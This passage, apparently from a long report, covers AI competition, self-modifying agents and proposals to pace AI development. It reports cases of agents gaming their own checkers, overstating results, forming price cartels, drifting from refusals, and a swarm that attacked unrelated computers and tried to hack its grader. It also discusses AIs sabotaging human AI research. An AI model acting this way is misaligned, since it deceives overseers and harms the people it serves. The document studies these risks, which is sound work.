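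Salib answers that AI systems might escape such a race by cooperating. They could show one another their code, and identical copies could predict each other's choices. The first systems able to improve themselves would also be few, which would make agreement easier. But he acknowledges that interpreting another system's code may be hard, and that people would probably keep building new systems until agreement broke down.

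He suggests that, to prevent this, the AI systems might also stop people from improving AI, by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. This might slow the race, but it would also be collusion against the people the systems are supposed to serve, and a public policy that relied on it would give up the control it was meant to keep.

The restraint would also not last once an AI could align its successor to itself. The AI would then have every reason to improve as far as it could, and its successor would share its goals even if those goals were bad for people. Salib thinks this ability is unlikely to come early unless alignment is easy, in which case people would probably solve it soon too. But he warns that people could lose the chance to solve it first by building superhuman systems too soon, because those systems would probably learn to align their successors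 before people learned to align the systems or their successors.

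## Experiments with AI agents that compete or change themselves

Since 2025, researchers have tested some of these ideas by letting real AI agents rewrite their own software, learn from their own notes and compete for money. These agents are far weaker than the systems Oesterheld and Salib have in mind, but some have already cheated, colluded or become less safe.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

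The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change to its code, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would require a proof. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) began with one simple coding agent, made up of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studied the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The new version attempted a set of programming problems and joined the archive if it could still edit code.

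The share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of repair tasks from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The full system also beat two reduced systems that Zhang and colleagues tested. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents were never used to make further improvements, and progress soon slowed. In the other, only the latest version could modify itself, so a bad change held back everything that came after it.

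The first comparison is evidence that self-improvement can build on itself. But the improvements were ordinary, such as a more precise editing tool and a routine that made several attempts and chose the best. After about two weeks of computing, the final agent did roughly as well on SWE-bench as the best open-source agent that people had designed and others had checked. Developers would therefore have lost little from a ban on this kind of self-modification in 2025, since people could make similar changes by hand.

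In a separate run, an agent clearly gamed its own test. The model sometimes pretended to use a tool, writing out a command and then an invented report that all the tests had passed. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to modify itself to stop doing this. They had the software add special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran, then checked whether the model was writing those markers itself. The agents could not see the checking code and were told to leave the markers alone. After only two modifications, one agent earned the maximum score of 2 by removing the markers, which prevented the checker from detecting the problem but did not solve it. The best agent that honestly tried to solve the problem scored 1.67.

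The score-based gates that Moser and colleagues and Wu and colleagues analysed have this weakness, because their guarantees cover only what the test measures. A system that selects for high scores would have selected the cheating agent over the honest one. One run on three programming tasks is too little evidence to establish how common such cheating is, but Zhang and colleagues found that it happened more often when the agents could see the checking code.

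Newer systems still have this problem. In July 2026 the start-up Weco announced that an agent had spent eight days rewriting another agent's code and had beaten a version that human engineers had refined for two years. In *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, the Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) notes that some of the project's speed-ups were false, and that hidden tests prevent cheating better than instructions not to cheat.

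In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the rules for choosing and testing agents, and the agents could not change those rules. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

### Drift away from safe behaviour

An agent may become less safe even if it never cheats. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines whether agents lose their safeguards while getting better at ordinary work, a problem it calls "misevolution". The study covers changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it does the steps of a job).

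In the main memory test, an agent built on the large open model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues then asked it for harmful code, with and without those notes in its prompt. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes but only 54.4% with them, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. (In the remaining cases, the agent didn't refuse but the attack failed.) Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself only raised refusals to 66.9%. Some of the drop in refusals may have come from filling the prompt with coding advice, regardless of who wrote it.

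Another test gave agents memories that the researchers had written. In each of 40 cases, the memories described past work in sales, customer service, medicine or finance in which a shortcut had earned good ratings. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then took the shortcut against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the memories, no model did so. In one case, a medical agent that had learned to reassure people advised a patient with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths. Because the researchers chose the memories, the test measures how badly a false lesson can mislead an agent, not how often agents learn one.

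In a simulation of customer service, an agent learned a false lesson from its own experience. It behaved safely for about 50 conversations, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to give refunds freely. Its safety fell sharply between one check and the next, so an inspector who had approved the agent at round 50 would have had no warning.

The workflow test began with an agent that answered coding questions in a single step. Software then searched for a better arrangement over 20 rounds and settled on one in which the agent wrote three answers and combined them. The agent's refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although nothing about the new arrangement looks dangerous. Shao and colleagues traced part of the change to the final step, which favored detailed answers. That preference usually helps with harmless requests, but it leads to more harmful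 answers when someone asks for malicious software.

Changes to the weights were harmful too. Every model tested became less safe after training on tasks it had set itself, and the decline was gradual in the two models that Shao and colleagues followed through 200 training steps. An agent that had taught itself to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. One model gave safe answers to 59.5% of harmful requests after training itself. Further training for safety raised this only to 62.75%, which was still below the rate before it trained itself.

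The tests of tools are harder to interpret. Across eight models, agents created or used tools insecurely in 65.5% of cases on average, but this figure does not separate a decline over time from poor skill at the start.

### Agents that learn from one another

If agents train one another without human correction, errors could spread through the whole group. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* with two groups of agents built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the first group, one agent wrote questions and another answered them, and both updated their weights in response. In the second, the agents discussed topics and saved summaries in memory, while their weights stayed fixed. Each group ran for 20 rounds. After each round, Wang and colleagues tried to break the agents' safeguards with 50 harmful requests and tested the agents' truthfulness on 817 questions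 about subjects such as health and law.

In the group that changed its weights, attacks succeeded more and more often, and the average severity of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the group with frozen weights, resistance to attack declined more slowly, but truthfulness fell faster. Wang and colleagues suggest that the summaries repeated and reinforced the agents' mistakes.

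They also offer a mathematical argument that no society of agents can keep evolving, receive no outside correction and stay safe. Let π* stand for ideal behaviour by human standards, and Θₜ for the agents' weights after t rounds. If the agents learn only from their own output, then

I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

where I measures how much the weights reveal about π*. Learning from their own output can't give the agents new information about human standards, much as copying a photocopy can't restore a blurred word.

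But the inequality allows the amount of information to stay the same, so it doesn't prove that safety must decline. To reach that conclusion, Wang and colleagues also assume that a behaviour becomes less likely when the training data contain no examples like it. This is plausible for rare behaviours, such as refusing an unusual but dangerous request. If an agent shows such a behaviour once in 10,000 answers, and each round of training uses 1,000 answers, about 90% of rounds will contain no examples of it. An outsider could add examples or restore an earlier version. Wang and colleagues propose both remedies but don't test them. Their argument is also about weights, so it doesn't explain the decline in the group whose weights were frozen.

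Wang and colleagues' other evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Some agents there embraced an invented religion called Crustafarianism, and others added details to a plan to destroy civilisation. They selected these striking cases and give no count of how many agents ignored or opposed such posts.

### What freezing the weights would prevent

These experiments allow a rough comparison between systems whose weights changed and systems whose weights did not.

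| What changed | Weights | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from past coding tasks | Frozen | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Order of steps | Frozen | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Training on self-set coding tasks | Changed | Safe answers to harmful requests | Over 62.75% | 59.5% |
| Training on another agent's questions | Changed | Severity of harmful answers, 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 4.1 |

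The first three rows come from Shao and colleagues and the last from Wang and colleagues. The models and tests differ, so the sizes of the falls can't be compared between rows. But the first two rows show that freezing the weights does not keep an agent safe. Only Wang and colleagues tested the same model with frozen and unfrozen weights. With frozen weights, one kind of decline was slower and another was faster. That comparison is imperfect because the frozen and unfrozen groups also did different work.

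Frozen weights make the damage easier to repair, since a person can delete the note about refunds and keep the rest. If the weights had changed, a developer could restore an older copy but would lose the useful learning along with the harmful.

If everyone obeyed a broader freeze that also covered memory and software, an agent would stay at the values in the "before" column. The freeze would also have kept the Darwin Gödel Machine at 20% on SWE-bench, unless people had improved it themselves.

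Some proposals would instead let an agent change itself if a person approves the change. These results suggest that a reviewer who only read the proposed change would often miss problems. The reviewer would probably have approved both the new workflow, which only asked for three answers instead of one, and the note that refunds please customers, which is true. To catch either problem, the reviewer would have to repeat the safety tests after each change. That could mean testing often, since the customer-service agent went wrong within ten conversations.

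### Inventing a training method

The self-training models in these experiments used recipes that people had invented. Full RSI would require AI systems to invent better ones. In October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presented a first test of this by Epoch AI. Owen and Bye chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked AI agents that had never seen it to find a method that worked as well, and gave the agents computing time worth thousands of dollars for experiments.

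OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the human method and did not fully solve the task.

This is only one problem, and a hard one, since matching a successful new research paper would be an achievement for most people in the field. AI could also speed up its own development through many small gains, without any such invention. Agents are improving quickly at the more routine work of training other models. The best score on the PostTrainBench benchmark rose from 9.9% to 23.2% in about six months, according to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026). In a smaller task, models tried to shorten the training of an image classifier. Claude Fable 5 set a new record but also gamed the rules, according to the forum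 post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*.

If a rule depended on human approval, the inflated write-ups might matter more than the low scores. The people approving a change would need to rerun the agent's experiments, because its account of them could be wrong.

### Training models to win customers and votes

Competition can change a model's behaviour even if the model never modifies itself. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write product descriptions, election messages and social media posts. The model wrote two versions of each item. Another language model, playing 20 different people, chose between them, and training reinforced the version the majority preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what these people would think of each version.

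El and Zou tested each trained model on 1,024 new items and compared it with the same model before training. The models had instructions to stay truthful. The largest effect was on Qwen's social media posts. After training by the second method, the simulated readers preferred its posts to the original model's 57.5% of the time, and the share containing false information rose from 1.66% to 4.79% (from about 17 posts to 49). In one post about a bombing, the model raised the number of deaths from 78 to 80.

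Other results were weaker. Falsehoods in Llama's social media posts became rarer, although readers liked the posts more. After the first kind of training, Qwen's product descriptions won only 50.1% of comparisons, almost no gain, yet the number of descriptions with misleading claims rose from about 9 to 15. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of by life story, misleading product claims and populist rhetoric still increased on average, but false claims in election messages did not.

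The experiment supports Hendrycks's point that selection can favour deception without anyone intending it. It is less clear that competition caused the deception, because a company with no rivals could also train a model on whatever customers liked and might get the same exaggerations. To isolate the effect of competition, the researchers would have needed to train a model for a seller with no competitors and compare the two. Real customers, unlike the simulated ones, could also check facts and might punish a seller who lied, although 56% of real people in a follow-up test preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions.

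A ban on self-modification would not have prevented any of this, because people changed the weights. A cap on the number of developers might not have prevented it either, since two competitors were enough.

### Price cartels among vending machines

More capable models have competed in simulations run by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. In its benchmark Vending-Bench 2, an agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year, buying stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. A model's score is the amount of money it ends with, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can write to one another, trade and send money.

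In July 2026 the Arena included GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents knew their rivals were AI systems but not which models. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, citing a TechCrunch report). If every customer chose the cheapest machine, that cut would cost Sol one cent a bottle and triple its sales.

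TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Opus 5 had averaged $11,182 when playing alone, so competition seems to have reduced its profits, even though the agents tried to fix prices. TechFeed also notes that Anthropic had reported days earlier that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. A model that does well when tested alone may still behave badly when it has rivals.

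Several Claude models colluded. Futurism reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had also formed a cartel. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose fixing prices in the Arena. The model also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate his prices. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8.

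Twelve runs are too few to rank the models with confidence. If both were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten. Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more because it dealt with the other agents much more. If so, it may have been no more inclined to collude each time it made contact.

These cartels give some support to Yudkowsky's expectation that AI systems will find ways to cooperate at people's expense, while Sol's betrayal lends some support to Drexler's hope that they will fail to keep such deals. Neither result comes close to testing a conspiracy among superintelligent systems. The agents had no instruction to respect competition law, colluding was an obvious way to make money, and they were scored only on the money they made. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models also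 knew they were in a simulation, so they may have treated the contest more like a board game than a business.

### Programs that fight, and the number of rivals

None of these contests varied the number of competitors while keeping everything else the same. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. It used Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. GPT-4.1 mini, a language model that stayed the same throughout, wrote the programs and proposed changes to them, and a search procedure kept the more successful versions.

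Kumar and colleagues first evolved programs, each against a single fixed opponent written by people. Together, these programs could beat or draw with 96.3% of the 294 human-written programs, but each was specialized and on average could do so against only 27.9%. They then ran contests over many rounds, in which each new program had to defeat the winners of earlier rounds. Programs from later rounds did better against human-written opponents they had never faced.

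The researchers varied how many past winners each new program faced. When it faced only the latest one, the programs often formed cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. When it faced up to ten, these cycles were 77% less common. More opponents made progress steadier in this game because a program could not win by exploiting one rival's weakness.

The 96 separate contests also produced programs that behaved more and more alike, although their code stayed different. This matters for the argument that many systems would keep one another in check, because competition may push rivals towards the same strategy, and the same weaknesses, even when they start out different. The tendency was weak, however, and Kumar and colleagues saw it only when they averaged over many contests.

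The Core War experiments varied the number of past opponents, which no longer adapted, whereas a cap on AI systems would change the number of rivals adapting at the same time. Core War also has no bystanders, so it can't be used to measure danger to people. Pham and colleagues did vary the number of players in their race game, but found no consistent effect. These experiments therefore don't clearly show whether two competing systems would be safer than ten.

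### The gap between these tests and the world

No experiment here combines competition with self-modification. The agents that rewrote themselves had no rivals that could defeat them, and the vending agents gained nothing by changing their own weights or code. Oesterheld's prediction that competition would push systems to change themselves in riskier ways remains untested.

A direct test seems possible even with current models. Researchers could run the vending contest with two sellers and with ten, and let the agents rewrite their own software in half of the runs. They could compare how often the agents formed cartels, and repeat the safety tests of Shao and colleagues on every agent before and after its run. They would need far more than twelve runs of each kind to detect anything but a very large difference.

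Such a test would still be short compared with real use, where systems might change themselves thousands of times. The later experiments covered 20 rounds, 100 conversations or 200 training steps, and *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) found no benchmark that followed an agent's safety over a long period of self-improvement. Over a longer period, a gradual decline in safety might level off, or it might continue until the safeguards were gone.

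The agents also had very little power. They could not copy themselves onto other machines, attack a rival's computers or stop the researchers from ending the test. Several of the models were small or already outdated when the results appeared. More capable systems might understand the purpose of a safety rule better and follow it more reliably. They might also be better at recognising a test, which would make good results weaker evidence of safety.

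People also still direct the actual work of improving AI. In its *Technical primer* of November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute writes that in some projects AI systems propose and test their own ideas, while people set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Most of the agents in these experiments had no such supervision from one round to the next. The experiments may therefore overstate how much AI systems drift at a careful company today. They may be a better guide to a company that has stopped checking its AI systems' work to keep up with rivals.

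## What competition has done to AI companies and automated markets

People still supervise research at the leading AI companies, but AI does a fast-growing share of it. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it will be too high if they give too much credit to routine work.

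### How fast AI research is speeding up

Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, and the company reported in an October securities filing that the share was above 90% in September. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues that the increase still implies that coding agents more than doubled what a researcher achieves. He assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

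In March 2026, Anthropic also surveyed 130 of its research employees, whose median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably.

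Claude does best when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic tests each new model by having it make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a project. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whether Claude's next step was better than the researcher's. The best model of April 2026 won 64% of these comparisons, against 51% for the best model of November 2025. The test can show that Claude improved, but not that it chooses better than researchers do, because the researcher had chosen badly in every case. In Epoch AI's test, models still fell well short when they had to invent a training method.

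OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) records how well the company's models predicted OpenAI's own code that they had not seen. METR calculated from these data that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. This measures how fast the models are improving, but not how much of the improvement is due to AI.

METR tried to separate the two at Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about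 twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main evidence METR could publish was an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, its scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4.

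METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled and the causes simply add up, it would have risen by about 20% without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change, but thought that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Epoch AI found that progress across the industry had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, around when companies began training models to reason at length. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace even when AI does little of the research.

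Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Competition therefore makes it harder for the public to find out how fast AI developers are progressing.

It also matters who decides when progress has become too fast. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible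 that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. In a comment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), she said she thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". Reasonable methods give answers from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company has a lot of room to decide that it has not yet reached its limit.

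### Promises to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out what safeguards it needs before building or releasing more dangerous models. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Each of ten developers could use the same reasoning to continue because the other nine had not stopped.

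The companies and their staff then began asking for a slowdown that would apply to everyone. In their June essay for Anthropic, Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. Fortune (2026) described this as a call for an industry-wide pause and noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The statement says each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone.

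In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. Amodei runs a competitor of OpenAI, but he wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere.

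This is some of the clearest evidence outside planned experiments that AI agents can cooperate against people's wishes. The danger came from the number and behaviour of the agents, so limiting the number of developers would not have removed it.

Amodei proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. The second is harder, partly because some forms of coordination between rival companies would be legally difficult without government support.

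Amodei still opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that a leading company can draw its rivals into a "race to the top" on safety. For example, when people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after hearing this a few times. If so, competition for staff can reward caution, just as passengers' concern for safety rewards careful airlines.

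Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company has to race to superintelligence to lead in this way, which encourages its rivals to race too. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. Nobody can directly check whether it does, because that depends on what the other companies would have done without Anthropic.

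### What the November delays achieve

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also said it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using that model to make future ones more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow longer. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

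Amodei called the six-week pause in pretraining very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic did not stop its other research, so much of the work that leads to those capabilities continues during the pause. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the pause's effect.

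Waiting before using new models would do more, if developers kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. The table gives estimates of how long the wait would postpone three milestones. The superintelligence estimates come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the others come from Lifland.

| Wait after training each model | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
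|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days (60 for superintelligence) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The effect is small because researchers continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model too, so both sets of estimates could contain the same mistakes.

These delays are short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei, in his September essay, hoped to have to improve alignment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver needs to stop, and that Amodei has offered to slow to 85 km/h. Lifland considers the 14-day wait useful practice, but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress.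 Since the US is nowhere near that far ahead of China, he concludes that such a long slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

These criticisms are about how much time the delay gives the world, whereas Amodei was describing what it costs Anthropic. A company can lose six weeks of sales from its next model while its progress towards dangerous capabilities is set back by only a few days. Investors did not seem alarmed by the cost. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

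### The flash crash

Automated systems have competed in financial markets for much longer. On 6 May 2010, they helped cause a crash that lasted only minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (2010) reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much for long, bought many of the first contracts. They soon sold them, often to one another, to reduce their holdings. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings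 grew by only about 200.

This trading raised the volume, so the first program sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, a program set to sell 9% of the volume goes from selling 900 a minute to 2,700. Other traders withdrew as prices fell. By 2:47 p.m. the Dow Jones index of leading shares was about 9% below its previous close, and shares in a few large companies had sold for a cent each.

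An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, prices recovered, and most shares were close to their earlier values by 3 p.m. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that high-frequency programs traded on the day of the crash in much the same way as on the three previous days. The danger came from how the programs interacted, and the high-frequency ones did not need to malfunction or conspire. Only 16 of more than 15,000 trading accounts were high-frequency, so limiting markets to a small number of fast systems would not necessarily have prevented the crash.

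People also contributed. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the futures market with orders he meant to cancel. Investigators found that he had been active that day, but how much he contributed is still disputed.

The five-second stop worked because the exchange could impose it on every trader at once. If one trading firm had paused alone, the others would have kept trading. Anthropic's 14-day wait is closer to one firm pausing alone.

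### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Automated competition can also harm people slowly, without a visible crisis. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) studied German petrol stations, which must report every price change to the authorities. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. It can monitor nearby rivals and change a station's prices many times a day.

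The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. They counted a station as a user if, for example, it began changing its prices more often and responding to rivals faster at about the same time. A station might adopt the software because its local market was already changing. To reduce this problem, they used the decisions of each brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt it.

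Adopting the software raised profit margins by an average of 9% at stations with local competitors, but not at stations without any. This makes it unlikely that the software raised margins just by predicting demand better. Where two stations competed, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software and did not change if only one did.

When rivals respond quickly, a company can have less reason to cut its prices. Suppose two petrol stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre, earning €500 a day. If one cuts its price by 2 cents a litre and attracts half of its rival's customers, it earns €600 a day until the rival responds. Once the rival matches the cut, each station earns €400 a day. The first station can profit from the cut if the rival takes a week to notice, but not if the rival's software responds within minutes. Both stations then earn more by keeping their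 prices high, even if their owners never speak.

Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. Freezing the programs' learning might have prevented this. But a fixed rule that immediately matched every price cut could also discourage stations from cutting prices.

The stations are better evidence about real competition than the vending-machine cartels, because they had real customers and the researchers could compare many local markets. The result also counts against the idea that two competing systems are safer than many, at least where the danger is collusion, since two were enough. That fits Drexler's view that collusion is easier among few participants. Short trials may miss this kind of harm, because margins rose so slowly that a six-month study of the same stations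 could have found none.

### Separating competition from other causes

There is only one race to build advanced AI, so researchers can't compare it with similar industries that have two competing developers, ten, or none. Anthropic faced close rivals both in February 2026, when it dropped its commitments to pause, and in November, when it delayed its next model, so competition alone can't explain both decisions. By November, AI was advancing faster, the OpenAI incident had happened, and the public was paying more attention to the risks.

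A developer without rivals would still have reasons to automate research, since this saves labour and produces better models. It might wait longer before using those models, but it might also feel less need to attract staff by having good safety practices, or to let outsiders inspect its work. The record from 2026 can't show which effect would be larger.

The evidence from markets does not apply directly to future AI. The trading programs could not resist the exchange's five-second stop, and the pricing software could not redesign itself or persuade its owners to keep using it. More capable systems might be able to do all of these things. They might also foresee and avoid a crash that simpler programs would cause. Even the AI agents of 2026 differ in important ways from the systems people fear. METR measured faster progress mostly on tasks with clear answers, but the danger may depend on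 how systems behave when nobody can easily tell whether they have done well.

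## Designs for one system or a small fixed set

During the flash crash, the futures exchange could stop every trader at once. Nobody has that power over AI developers, but several writers have described how a single AI system, a group of systems or an international project could hold it. None of their designs has been built, so they can't show that such a plan would work, but they help to show what it would need and which of its parts conflict.

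### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a system, the AI Nanny, that would keep the world safe while people worked out how to build a superintelligence they could trust. It would be more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people are more intelligent than apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge force of robots. Its goals would include ending disease and scarcity, blocking any technology that threatened its work, and avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance. Within 200 years it would hand control to a more intelligent AI.

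The Nanny would also have a strong inhibition against changing its goals or quickly raising its own intelligence. Goertzel accepts that this would limit what it could do, but he thinks the trade-off is worthwhile for a limited time. A later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a version that would permanently hold back dramatically superhuman AI.

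Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technological progress, that it lets small groups do more and more damage, and that people are losing the ability to monitor it. He also assumes that a Nanny would be much easier to build than a self-improving AI that kept its good intentions. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making a Nanny safe would mean solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. In a comment on Althaus's forum post *LINK* (2011), Vladimir Nesov thought a Nanny might be even harder to build, because its designers would face the usual problems and also have to make it grant one specific wish.

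The freeze removes one problem, since a system that never redesigns itself does not have to keep its goals intact through thousands of redesigns. But its designers would still have to give it the right goals before it took control of the world's robots, because it would be far more capable than they were and they could not easily overrule it afterwards. Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore seem right about most of what makes a powerful AI dangerous.

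Goertzel calls mistaken goals a tough problem without a perfect solution. He would tell the Nanny to stay open to the possibility that it is misreading its goals, but concedes it might misread that instruction too.

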